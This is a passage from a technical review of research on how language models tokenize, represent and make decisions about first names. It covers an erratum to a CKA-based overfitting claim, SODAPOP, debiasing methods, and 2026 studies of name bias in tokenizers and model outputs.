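where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if examples that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. For example, two layers might each represent three sentences with one number per sentence. If the first layer gives the sentences the values 1, 0 and −1 and the second gives them 2, 0 and −2, CKA is 1, because the sentences have the same pattern in both. If the second layer gives them 1, −2 and 1 instead, CKA is 0.

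CKA does not change if one rotates all the vectors in a layer or multiplies them by the same number. This makes it useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose vector entries have no natural correspondence. Wolfe and Caliskan considered the insensitivity to scaling helpful because vectors in the upper layers of BERT and GPT-2 point in a narrow range of directions. But scaling does not change the vectors' directions, and subtracting the column averages does more to address the problem.

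For each name, the researchers used CKA to compare a matrix of its 1,000 contextual embeddings from one layer with a matrix of its initial embeddings for the same 1,000 sentences. They reported that rarer names were less similar to their initial embeddings. The correlations between frequency and CKA ranged from .174 to .702, except in GPT-2's first layer, where the correlation was −.299. The highest was in BERT's semantic layer. Because rare names had stable vectors that seemed to have moved far from their initial embeddings, the researchers concluded that the models had overfitted them.

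### The erratum

In an erratum of a few sentences, Wolfe explains that the code had swapped the rows and columns of each layer's matrix before passing it to the CKA function. After correcting this, he "could not show that statistically significant correlations exist" between name frequency and similarity to the initial embedding in the models studied. The erratum contains no corrected figures and does not mention self-similarity, which does not use the CKA function.

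A small calculation, which is not from the erratum, shows what the transposition did. Suppose a name appears in two sentences and its vectors have three entries:

| | Initial embedding | Contextual embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, −2) |
| Sentence B | (2, 0, −2) | (2, −2, 0) |

In the correct orientation, the rows are sentences. The initial embedding is the same in both rows, so subtracting the column averages of 2, 0 and −2 leaves a matrix of zeros. The numerator and denominator of the CKA formula are then both 0, so CKA is undefined.

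In the transposed version, the three entries become the examples and the two sentences become the columns. The columns already have an average of 0. The matrices in the formula are now

- YᵀX = [8, 8; 4, 4], whose squared norm is 64 + 64 + 16 + 16 = 160,
- XᵀX = [8, 8; 8, 8], whose norm is 16, and
- YᵀY = [8, 4; 4, 8], whose norm is √160 = 12.65.

CKA is then 160 / (16 × 12.65) = .79. The transposed calculation gives an ordinary-looking number where the correct one gives no value, which may be why the error was easy to miss.

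The number is not linear CKA between the layers, but it does measure something. If all the contextual embeddings have the same length and their entries average zero, as they do here, it equals

(average of rᵢ²) / √(average of rᵢⱼ²),

where rᵢ is the correlation between the initial embedding and the contextual embedding in sentence i, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the contextual embeddings in sentences i and j, including each one with itself. In the example, the correlations with the initial embedding are 1 and .5, so their squares average .625. The squares of the correlations between contextual embeddings also average .625, and .625/√.625 = .79. If the contextual embeddings were identical, the result would simply be their squared correlation with the initial embedding.

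The published averages fit this reading. For whole names in BERT, they fall from .860 in the first layer to .064 in the last, as a squared correlation would if each layer moved the vector further from its starting point. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one entry dominates the vectors in XLNet's last layer. The squared correlation between such a vector and an ordinary one with 768 entries should be around 1/768, or .0013, and the averages for that layer are .002 for whole names and .001 for split ones.

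### Why correcting the code does not rescue the argument

Linear CKA, computed correctly, can't measure how far a name has moved from its initial embedding, because it compares how vectors vary across sentences and a fixed vector doesn't vary. In XLNet and T5, the input to the first layer is just the token's initial embedding, because these models handle word order inside their layers. All 1,000 rows of that input are therefore identical, and the result is either undefined or noise from rounding error.

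BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to the initial embedding, so the rows differ slightly when the name appears at different positions in different sentences. CKA can then be computed, but it measures whether sentences with the name in similar positions also produce similar contextual embeddings. This has almost nothing to do with whether the model has overfitted the name.

The missing correlations in the erratum therefore leave open whether rare names stay close to their initial embeddings. The withdrawn figures might contain some information about this, since the transposed calculation resembles a squared correlation with the initial embedding. But nobody has validated the calculation as a measure of distance, and it has the same problem with split names as self-similarity.

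The problem is perhaps worse for split names. To represent Latisha, the model's layers must change the shared initial embedding of "La" into something more specific. A split name should therefore move further from its initial embedding than a whole name does, even when the model has learned it well. Most rare names are split, so a large distance from the initial embedding would not show that the model had overfitted them.

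Overfitting ordinarily means that a model does better on its training data than on new data, a difference that neither self-similarity nor CKA measures. To test for it more directly, researchers could hide rare and common names in sentences from BERT's training text and in similar sentences written later, then compare how well BERT predicts the words around them. A larger drop from old sentences to new ones for the rare names would be evidence of overfitting.

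Only the first step of the argument remains. In these four models, the vectors of rarer names vary less between sentences, partly because tokenizers split these names more often. This lower variation is compatible with overfitting, underfitting, or neither.

### The claim after the erratum

The withdrawn claim is still easy to find. The conference publisher's page for Wolfe and Caliskan links to the erratum, but the abstract there still includes the correlation of .702 and the statement that representations of rare names are "overfit to a lower number of observed contexts". The paper's citation record, which researchers can copy into reference software, contains the same abstract and does not mention the erratum. The word "Overfitting" is also in the title, so it appears in the reference list of every paper that cites the study.

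Later papers mostly cite Wolfe and Caliskan's paper for other findings. An and Rudinger cite it for differences in frequency, tokenization and internal representations. They also confirmed, with a different list of names, that BERT's tokenizer keeps white and male names whole more often. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, cite only the association tests, which they describe as finding that women's names are more strongly associated with family and minority names with unpleasantness. But Wolfe and Caliskan correlated frequency with association scores within those groups and did not compare the groups with men's or white names.

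Jeoung and colleagues adopted the method itself in 2023, seven months after the erratum, which they do not mention. They trained GPT-2 further on their questions about social situations, then applied cosine similarity and linear CKA to their lists of common and rare names. They compared different names with one another, whereas Wolfe and Caliskan compared one name's vectors across sentences. In the last layer, the rare names were less similar to one another than the common names were. Jeoung and colleagues therefore call the rare names "less contextualized", although Wolfe and Caliskan treated high similarity as a lack of contextualization. The two results don't conflict, because each rare name could have a vector that is stable across sentences but far from those of other rare names.

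Jeoung and colleagues also note that cosine similarity and CKA show the same trends, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But they define the inputs to CKA as the embeddings of two randomly selected names. For two single vectors, each written as a column, the formula reduces to

(x · y)² / (|x|² |y|²),

which is the square of their cosine similarity. If their code follows this definition, the two measures had to agree, so the second adds no independent support. This version also treats the entries of a vector as the examples, which is the same orientation that caused the error in the original study.

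In the most recent of these papers, Nayeem and Rafiei cite the study for the idea that models may represent rarer names "less reliably". They avoid the word "overfitting", but their claim still goes beyond the self-similarity result, since a vector that changes little between sentences is not necessarily unreliable. They use linear CKA to compare the initial embeddings of 7,460 names across 17 versions of current open models, in all of which each name is a single token. Linear CKA suits this comparison because each row is a different name, so the rows vary. Models from the same family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma, arranged the names more similarly (average CKA .694) than models from different families did (.544).

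## Token count and demographic group as separate causes of behaviour

Differences between name vectors matter most if they change a model's answers. An and Rudinger looked for such changes in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa after training each model to answer questions about social situations. They tested whether differences in how the models treat names come from a name's demographic group or its number of tokens. Because the two are usually correlated, An and Rudinger compared names of the same token length from different groups, and names of different token lengths from the same group.

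An and Rudinger first repeated Wolfe and Caliskan's tokenizer comparison on 5,748 names from US voter files. Each name occurred at least 200 times, and more than half of its bearers belonged to one racial group. BERT's tokenizer again kept white names and men's names whole most often. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar, except that many Asian names also stayed whole. They then counted how often 608 of these names appear in Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. Whole names were more common on average than split ones, but among the split names, frequency varied little with the number of tokens.

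### How SODAPOP works

An association test can only find associations with the words its designers chose. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that generates the words automatically. The method uses Social IQa, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one question, Kai makes a wish and believes it will come true, and the task is to describe Kai. The right answer is "a believing person", and one wrong answer is "a cynical person". The right answer would be the same for Nancy or Latisha, so a model that responds differently to them must be using the name.

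The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a question and its right answer. Have RoBERTa replace up to three tokens of the answer, which produces many wrong answers. For example, "a very aggressive and talkative person" becomes "a very secretive and arrogant person".
2. Put a name into the question and have the trained model choose between the right answer and two of the wrong ones.
3. For each word w and name n, compute the success rate:

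SR(w, n) = (wrong answers containing w that the model chooses with name n) / (all wrong answers containing w that appear with name n)

When the name was Nichelle, wrong answers containing "violent" misled the model in 183 of 5,457 cases. An and Rudinger report this as 3.28 percent, but it works out to 3.35 percent.

The method assumes that the generated answers are wrong. An and colleagues rated a random sample from 1 to 5. The answers averaged about 3.8 for grammar and 1.8 for plausibility, so most were readable but clearly worse than the right answer.

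An and Rudinger built 4.84 million questions from 50 Social IQa items. They pooled the wrong answers generated with different names and used the same pool for every name. For BERT, this gave each name a vector of 736 success rates, one for each word that occurred often enough. Unlike an embedding, this vector describes the model's answers.

The study used up to 30 first names for each combination of four racial groups, two genders, and one, two or three tokens. With BERT's tokenizer, this gave 686 names in total. Of the 24 combinations, 22 had the full 30 names. The other two were three-token Asian names, with seven for men and 19 for women.

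### Telling two groups apart

To compare two groups, An and Rudinger averaged the success-rate vectors of three random names from each. They assigned every name to the group whose average was closer. Suppose there are only two words, and the averages are (3.4, 2.0) for one group and (3.0, 2.4) for the other. A name with the vector (3.3, 2.1) is .14 from the first average and .42 from the second, so the test assigns it to the first group. The score is the share of names assigned correctly. A score of about .5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two groups, and a score of 1 means it sorts every name correctly.

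In BERT, almost all pairs of groups scored close to 1. Race made a difference when gender and token count were the same. For example, the test perfectly separated Black women's whole names from white women's whole names. Token count also made a difference within a single group, such as between Black women's one-token and three-token names. Gender had a somewhat less consistent effect. White men's and white women's whole names scored above .8, but Asian men's and Asian women's whole names were indistinguishable.

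The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa pointed the same way but were weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that different tokenizers and training could explain this. They also found only nine Hispanic men's names and eight Hispanic women's names that the two models keep whole, and such small groups may have weakened the results too. The models may also split a name at the start of an item but keep it whole after a space, which makes the token counts less reliable.

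They did not test XLNet or T5. The GPT-2 they describe is the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Wolfe and Caliskan used the smallest.

### What the separation means

The test scores the same six names that it uses to compute the averages. Each of these names makes up a third of its own group's average, so it will nearly always be closer to that average than to the other group's, even if the groups don't differ. With 30 names per group, guessing would get 27 of the other 54 right, and counting the six as correct would raise the score to 33/60, or .55. For the 17 whole Hispanic names in GPT-2, the same calculation gives 11.5/17, or .68. This can't explain scores near 1, but it makes middling scores for small groups look better than they are. The p-values don't have this problem, because An and Rudinger repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of six names, on 10,000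 random regroupings.

A score near 1 shows that a difference is consistent, but even a tiny difference can be consistent across hundreds of words, so the score doesn't measure how much the names change the model's answers. In the original SODAPOP study, a similar test separated Black women's names from white women's names with an accuracy of .90. Yet wrong answers containing "violent" misled BERT only 3.9 percent more often with the Black names, relative to the average for the two groups. If that average were 3.35 percent, the difference would be .13 percentage points. The word with the largest difference was "innocent", at 6.0 percent. In a single question, "vicious", "brutal" and "ruthless" were 6 to 7 percent more successful with Black women's names and "educated" was 7 percent more successful with white women's names, which fits familiar stereotypes, but these words rarely changed the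 answer.

The comparisons also don't control for frequency. Names kept whole are more common than split ones, so a difference between them could come from frequency alone. Comparing two-token names with three-token names is more informative, because An and Rudinger found that they have similar frequencies. Nearly all pairs of groups in BERT separated almost perfectly, so most pairs of two-token and three-token groups probably did too, which suggests that token count has some independent effect. A direct test would be to force the tokenizer to split a name it normally keeps whole and check whether the model's answers change.

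For race, comparisons between whole names are the most convincing because whole names share no tokens. Split names from one group may share pieces, such as a common first syllable, and could resemble one another for that reason. But even among whole names, white names may be more common than Black ones, and some Black women's names are also ordinary words. The results show that token count alone can't explain how BERT treats these groups of names, but the remaining difference may not come entirely from race.

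Holding token count fixed may explain why the later test separated Black names by gender so much better than the original study did. In the original study, An and colleagues used k-means, which sorted the vectors into two clusters without group labels. The clusters matched gender with an accuracy of .98 for white names but only .58 for Black names. K-means tends to divide vectors along their largest difference, which among Black names could be whether a name is whole or split into several tokens. The later test was also easier because it was given the group of each of its six starting names.

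### Balanced training data

An and Rudinger next tried to remove the differences by balancing the names in the training questions. They copied the questions and replaced the names with random ones so that every racial group, gender and token count occurred equally often. This made the training set 16 times larger, with more than half a million questions. BERT trained on the larger set was still about 60 percent accurate on ordinary Social IQa questions, but nearly all groups remained easy to tell apart.

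They reason that if the differences had come mainly from the Social IQa training, balanced questions should have removed most of them. In the introduction they conclude that pretraining is the main source, but in discussing the experiment they say only that it "contributes". The weaker claim is better supported. Their test measures whether a difference is consistent rather than its size, so balanced questions could have made the differences much smaller without lowering the scores. Balanced questions also leave the name's tokens and initial embeddings largely unchanged, and a model can respond differently to different inputs without having learned anything about race from the questions.

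*Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (An, 2025) gives better evidence that the associations come from pretraining. None of the names in the original SODAPOP experiments occurred in the Social IQa training questions, so BERT could not have learned associations with those names from these questions. Balancing the names in the pretraining text itself might work better, but An and Rudinger leave this open.

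The table shows two of the four methods of removing bias from BERT that An reports in full. INLP finds the directions in a model's vectors that reveal race or gender and removes them. Counterfactual data augmentation retrains the model on text in which words for one group replace words for another. The numbers are k-means accuracies, so .5 is ideal.

| | Original BERT | INLP for race | INLP for gender | Augmentation for race | Augmentation for gender |
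|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Black women | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .88 |
| White men, Black men | .84 | .84 | .84 | .90 | .88 |
| White women, white men | .98 | .98 | .98 | .98 | .88 |
| Black women, Black men | .58 | .86 | .90 | .54 | .62 |

INLP for race did not make white and Black names harder to tell apart. INLP for gender made Black women's and men's names much easier to tell apart, although it is meant to do the opposite. Perhaps it removed some other difference by which the names had been clustered. A third method, SentenceDebias, left clustering accuracy unchanged in all 16 comparisons. The fourth, stronger dropout during training, mostly left it unchanged or raised it slightly.

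In later work, An trained larger models to give the same prediction for prompts that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the name. This reduced stereotyped predictions of people's occupations without harming question answering, but results on other fairness tests were mixed.

### A remedy for rare words

If rarity is part of the problem, a model could instead learn more about rare words from the same text. In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) tried this by changing the training target for missing tokens. Normally, the target is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others, so a rare token seldom gets a target above 0. Syntactic smoothing gives the right token only 1 − α and divides α among the other tokens, with the largest shares going to tokens used as the same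 parts of speech. If the right token is Nancy and α is .5, half of the target goes to Nancy and most of the rest to other tokens that are usually nouns, including rare ones.

Frequency bias was measured by giving the model pairs of sentences and checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. In one pair, the grammatical sentence ends in "are known" and the ungrammatical one in "are replied", so the grammatical sentence also has the more common word. The frequency bias is the model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has much more common words, minus its accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has much rarer ones.

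| | Frequency bias, percentage points | Accuracy on all pairs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.8 | 71.4 |
| Uniform smoothing, α = .5 | 2.7 | 73.0 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = .5 | −0.2 | 72.1 |

Syntactic smoothing removed almost all of the bias. But uniform smoothing, which ignores parts of speech and gives every other token an equal share, achieved most of that reduction. Syntactic smoothing lowered accuracy on one of two tests of logical inference between sentences, from 69.6 to 67.2 percent.

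The experiment used a small eight-layer model and about 10 million tokens of text, much of it transcribed speech. Diehl Martinez and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan's findings and expect their own method to reduce bias against rare names, but they did not test any names. The method doesn't change the tokenizer, which would still split Latisha. It also pulls rare tokens towards the average of all tokens with a similar grammatical role. A model could then learn that Latisha is a noun but not that it is usually a woman's name.

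### Whether embedding scores predict behavior

An and Rudinger did not check whether the names that misled BERT most also had the most negative embeddings. Other researchers have looked for such a link, mostly with words other than first names.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias in older word vectors by removing selected training sentences or moving the finished vectors. After each change, they measured the WEAT score and the bias of a system that used the vectors either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest correlation was moderate and appeared only in the pronoun task, with one of the two types of vector. The other type, fastText, builds words partly from fragments and gave less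 predictable results, so models with subword tokenizers may be no easier to judge. The English tests used general words for men and women instead of first names. Only the Spanish test of bias against migrants used lists of names, and it showed no overall trend either.

Part of the problem was a mismatch between the two measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. When the WEAT score was 0, the pronoun system's accuracy score still differed by about .1 between stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases.

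The link is no more reliable in contextual models. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. For race, CEAT scores barely correlated with bias in two tests of toxic-language detection (−.06 and −.05). They correlated at .67 with differences in the sentiment of generated text, but that test covered only 12 of the models and left out XLNet. Delobelle and colleagues found that a measure from Tan and Celis correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations, though with only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation between internal bias and behaviour disappeared when the two measurements used different datasets (r² = .025).

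The closest test with first names is a 2025 study by An and colleagues, which located names along a gender direction. They put 470 names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked four models to predict the occupation. Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to identify a dietitian correctly when the biography had a woman's name, and a pastor when it had a man's name. For each occupation, the researchers then measured how closely its predicted probability followed the names' positions along the gender direction. Across occupations, this measure correlated with the bias in the models' answers at .61 for Llama and .76 for Mistral-7B. The embeddings therefore gave some indication of bias, but this method missed biased predictions for nurses and journalists and wrongly suggested bias for physicians and accountants.

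Changing a model's associations can also change its decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three open models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. The models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income in most settings. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but it concerns words for gender rather than first names, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways.

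A strong association doesn't necessarily affect a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames. The models divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname, then scored identical applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid under different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its application scores differed by only .01 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on application scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

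Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was .20. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.59 to .79, so the true correlation could still be strong. Abdullah X also measured associations through the models' answers, not their embeddings. Each application included four kinds of relevant evidence, which may have limited the surname's effect. In Wang and Song's test, famous names raised leadership ratings when an applicant's profile contained little other information.

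## First names in the tokenizers and models of 2026

Most current models have larger vocabularies than BERT and its contemporaries, which leaves more room for whole first names. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 497,583 one-word first names, mostly from Florida's June 2022 voter register. Only 23,095 of the names, or 4.6 percent, are a single token in at least one tokenizer.

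BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 are not in the panel, so the study can't show how tokenizers have changed on the same list of names. The panel's tokenizers also show only eight different patterns in which common names they keep whole. Those of GPT-4, OLMo-3 and Phi-4 keep exactly the same common names whole, and those of GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models also match one another.

The number of names kept whole ranges from 4,998 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 in that of Aya, a multilingual model. DeepSeek's figure looks too low. The other tokenizers each keep at least 5,051 names whole when the name is capitalized and follows a space, as it usually does within a sentence, while DeepSeek's count is zero. It would be very strange for a vocabulary this large to have no token for "John" after a space, so the script probably mishandled spaces for this one tokenizer. If so, the number of names that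 all 12 tokenizers keep whole, 4,052, is also too low, but the number that at least one keeps whole should hardly be affected.

### Which groups' names stay whole

Most names in a voter register are rare, and any tokenizer would probably split them. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore compared groups using 7,469 names, each shared by at least 100 people and belonging at least 70 percent of the time to one racial group and one gender.

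| | Names | Whole in at least one tokenizer | Whole in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |

White men's names rank highest and Black women's lowest, as they did in BERT, where Wolfe and Caliskan found 61.9 and 8.1 percent respectively. Black men's names have dropped from second place in BERT to sixth of eight. This is probably due more to the much longer list of names, 648 instead of 32, than to the tokenizers.

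Part of the gap between groups must come from how common and how long the names are. To adjust for this, Nayeem and Rafiei fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each property of a name, with the others held fixed, changes the odds that at least one tokenizer keeps the name whole.

| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names, compared with women's | 3.36 | 2.98 to 3.78 |
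| Asian names, compared with white | 1.55 | 1.26 to 1.91 |
| Hispanic names, compared with white | .47 | .41 to .55 |
| Black names, compared with white | .42 | .36 to .50 |
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher | 2.94 | 2.74 to 3.15 |
| Length, one standard deviation higher | .51 | .48 to .55 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a white name has a 50 percent chance of staying whole, its odds are .5/.5 = 1. With an odds ratio of .42, a Black name of the same gender, frequency and length has odds of .42, which is a probability of .42/1.42, or about 30 percent. If the white name's chance is only 20 percent, its odds are .25, and the Black name's odds are .105, a 9.5 percent chance. The Black name is therefore 59 percent as likely to stay whole in the first example and 48 percent as likely in the second, not 42 percent. *Foundational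 Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for doctors, explains that an odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than the ratio of the two probabilities does.

The shares of Black and white names that stay whole (17.6 and 47.2 percent) give an unadjusted odds ratio of .24 for Black names. Frequency, length and gender therefore account for some of the gap, but a good deal of it remains. The adjustment doesn't narrow the gap for men's names, which have an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.87.

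The adjusted figures measure a name's frequency by the number of people who have it in the records. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from text, where men's names tend to be much more common than women's, as Wolfe and Caliskan found. A man's name and a woman's name with 1,000 voters each are therefore probably not equally common in the text a tokenizer learned from. The same applies to the odds ratio of 1.55 for Asian names, because Florida has relatively few Asian voters, and a name like Wei can be rare there but common in text from the rest of the world. The adjusted figures therefore don't show that tokenizers treat equally frequent strings differently by race or gender. The raw gap is still real, and any test that compares Black and white names in these models will tend to compare names split into several tokens with names kept whole.

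### How NameTrace scores a name

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether splitting a name changes what a model computes from it. They applied a method they call NameTrace to three open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. They used 200 pairs of names, with 25 pairs from each of the eight groups. In each pair, all three tokenizers keep one name whole and split the other into two or three tokens.

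The matched pairs within a group are those with the lowest total difference between the two names. This total is the sum of the difference in the logarithm of the number of bearers, 0.25 for each letter of difference in length, and penalties if the names differ in their first letter or in how strongly they belong to the group. One extra letter therefore counts as much as a 28 percent difference in the number of bearers.

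The prompts put each name into one of four settings: a graduate fellowship, a software internship, a clinical assessment or a small-business loan. Each prompt includes a short file of strong, borderline or weak evidence. The borderline internship file, for example, lists a 3.1 grade average, basic Python, one class project and mixed interview notes. The prompt ends "In one adjective, [NAME] seems", so the model's next word would describe the candidate.

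NameTrace measures an earlier stage. It takes the model's vector at this point from a middle layer (18 in Qwen, 12 in Llama, 10 in Ministral) and converts it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. The score, which Nayeem and Rafiei call concept accessibility, is the average of the adjectives' weights, with each weight counted in proportion to the adjective's probability:

S(name) = Σₐ P(a | name) × wₐ

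The weights come from SentiWordNet, a database that rates how positive or negative words are, and are rescaled to run from −5 to 5. For the clinical setting, Nayeem and Rafiei reverse the signs, so a higher score means greater concern about the patient. "Worried" has a weight of 4.06, while "healthy" has a weight of −2.88.

Take Emily, which a tokenizer may keep whole, and Emilee, which it may split into "Emi" and "lee". The weights below are the real ones for the fellowship, but the probabilities are invented, and four of the eight adjectives are left out:

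| | promising (.94) | competent (2.92) | excellent (5.00) | weak (−.89) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | .40 | .30 | .10 | .20 | 1.574 |
| Emilee | .40 | .28 | .09 | .23 | 1.439 |

Emily's score is .376 + .876 + .500 − .178 = 1.574. The gap between the names is .135, close to the average that Nayeem and Rafiei found for this task. Only a small shift in probability produces this gap, as the probabilities of the three favorable adjectives add up to .80 for Emily and .77 for Emilee.

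Some of the weights are odd. "Excellent" counts for 5.00 and "outstanding" for only 2.03, less than "competent", perhaps because "outstanding" can also mean "unpaid". In the clinical setting, "worried" counts two and a half times as much as "sick". The direction of the results doesn't depend on the weights. Without them, the combined probability of the adjectives on the favorable side (or the concerned side, for patients) is still 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points higher for whole names.

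### Gaps between whole and split names

Nayeem and Rafiei used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers and the other half to measure the gaps. A positive number means whole names score higher. The last column gives the same measurement at the model's output, where it would pick the next word.

| | Average of the three models | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
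| Fellowship: promise | .131 | .366 | .026 | .001 | −.027 |
| Hiring: competence | .072 | .200 | .013 | .004 | −.100 |
| Clinical: concern | .059 | .170 | .004 | .004 | −.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | .051 | .154 | .002 | −.003 | .081 |

All four averages in the first column are significantly above zero, but Qwen accounts for more than 90 percent of each. Llama's gaps are positive but tiny. Ministral shows no clear difference for the fellowship and a small but significant advantage for split names in lending. It is hard to tell whether Qwen responds more strongly to splitting, because probabilities computed from a middle layer may be more spread out in one model than in another.

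The result also depends on the layer and the adjectives. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended the test to eight models, they had to use adjectives that are single tokens in all eight, and their procedure selected layer 30 for Qwen instead of 18. Qwen's clinical gap rose from .170 to .984, and its lending gap became slightly negative, but not significantly. In a separate comparison of training stages, a version of Qwen3-4B measured at layer 18 had a clinical gap of −.056. The paper lists more than one version of this model, which might explain the difference, but a measure that varies this much is an unreliable basis for claims about any one task. Across the eight models, 23 of the 32 gaps were positive, 20 of them significantly.

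The output figures deserve more attention than the paper gives them. In the hiring task, the average gap changes sign at the output, so split names get the better adjectives. In the eight-model test, seven models significantly favored split names for hiring at the output, while only five significantly favored whole names at the middle layer, so the reversed effect is more consistent than the original one. For patients, the reversal means that the models' next words express more concern about people with split names.

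Nayeem and Rafiei interpret the change as later layers redirecting a signal from earlier ones. That may be right, but the output is better evidence of how a model would describe an applicant. Next-word probabilities carry information about a model's stated judgments. For 398 ordinary words, Hodel and colleagues found a correlation of .73 between association scores computed from such probabilities and the pleasantness ratings Mistral-7B-Instruct gave when asked.

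Averaged over the three models, the middle-layer gap is positive in all eight groups of names and largest for Black names in all four tasks. In the fellowship task, the gap is .165 for Black names and .094 to .128 for the other racial groups. The gap for Black names is between whole and split Black names, so it doesn't measure how Black names score relative to white ones. With 25 test pairs per racial group, the confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

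### What the matched names leave open

The main problem is again that names are matched by how many people have them. Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in each model's training data, and they describe splitting as a predictor of the score, not as an isolated cause.

The limit is more serious than that wording suggests. Suppose two names each have 500 voters and six letters. If the tokenizer keeps one whole and splits the other, the most likely reason is that the whole one occurs more often in text, perhaps as a surname, a town or the name of a celebrity. Matching names on voters and length, then selecting pairs that are tokenized differently, therefore tends to pair names that also differ in how often they occur in text, which nobody measured. The gap could come from splitting, from the whole names appearing more often in the model's training text, or from both.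 An and Rudinger's comparison of two-token names with three-token ones in BERT had less of this problem.

Two further tests don't resolve this. In one, Nayeem and Rafiei used the average gap in the first half of the pairs to predict the gap in the second half. Subtracting the prediction reduced the fellowship gap from .131 to .004 and the lending gap from .051 to .014, so a few unusual names can't explain the result. But the prediction would work just as well if the whole names are better known in both halves.

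In the other test, they changed the models' vectors directly. From the vectors of favorable and unfavorable adjectives, they computed a direction that represents a quality such as competence. They moved the whole name's vector along this direction and the split name's vector the opposite way, had the model choose one of the two candidates, then repeated this with the moves reversed. The choice shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, moving the vectors along unrelated or random directions had weaker effects.

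This is good evidence that the direction affects decisions. But Nayeem and Rafiei chose the strength of the push, so the natural difference between Emily and Emilee may be too small to change a decision.

### Names and model answers in 2026

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small models that run on a researcher's own hardware choose which of two first names better fits a sentence. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers each. The order of the names mattered most, with the odds of picking the first name 2.5 to 22 times the odds of picking the second. All five models were also more likely to choose women's names, and the odds for a man's name were 22 to 55 percent lower. Four favored names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s, which is partly sensible because one of the sentences is about a 45th birthday.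 Race had the weakest effect. Names more associated with white people had 12 to 21 percent higher odds in three models and 2 to 6 percent lower odds in the other two, so the abstract's claim of a preference for white names doesn't hold for every model. The number of tokens in a name made little difference to the choices, though Bhetwal and colleagues judged this from a plot of averages and left token count out of their regression.

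Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short self-introductions such as "Hi, I'm [NAME]. I enjoy quiet moments at home." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, and only the name changed. Of 2,964 comparisons with white names, 116 were significant after correction for the number of tests. Most average gaps were small. Models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6.0 percentage points less often and aggressive 1.2 points more often. But all 19 models rated people with Arab names and people with Black names as hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 points respectively. Törnberg suspects that training against discrimination in hiring has overcorrected. The texts contain almost nothing relevant to the questions,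 so names can affect the answers more than they would in a real application. The age a name suggests may also play a part, since the Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable.

Other tests have found no significant effect of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between asking the models to rate the applicants and asking them to rank them made about as much difference as changing the names.
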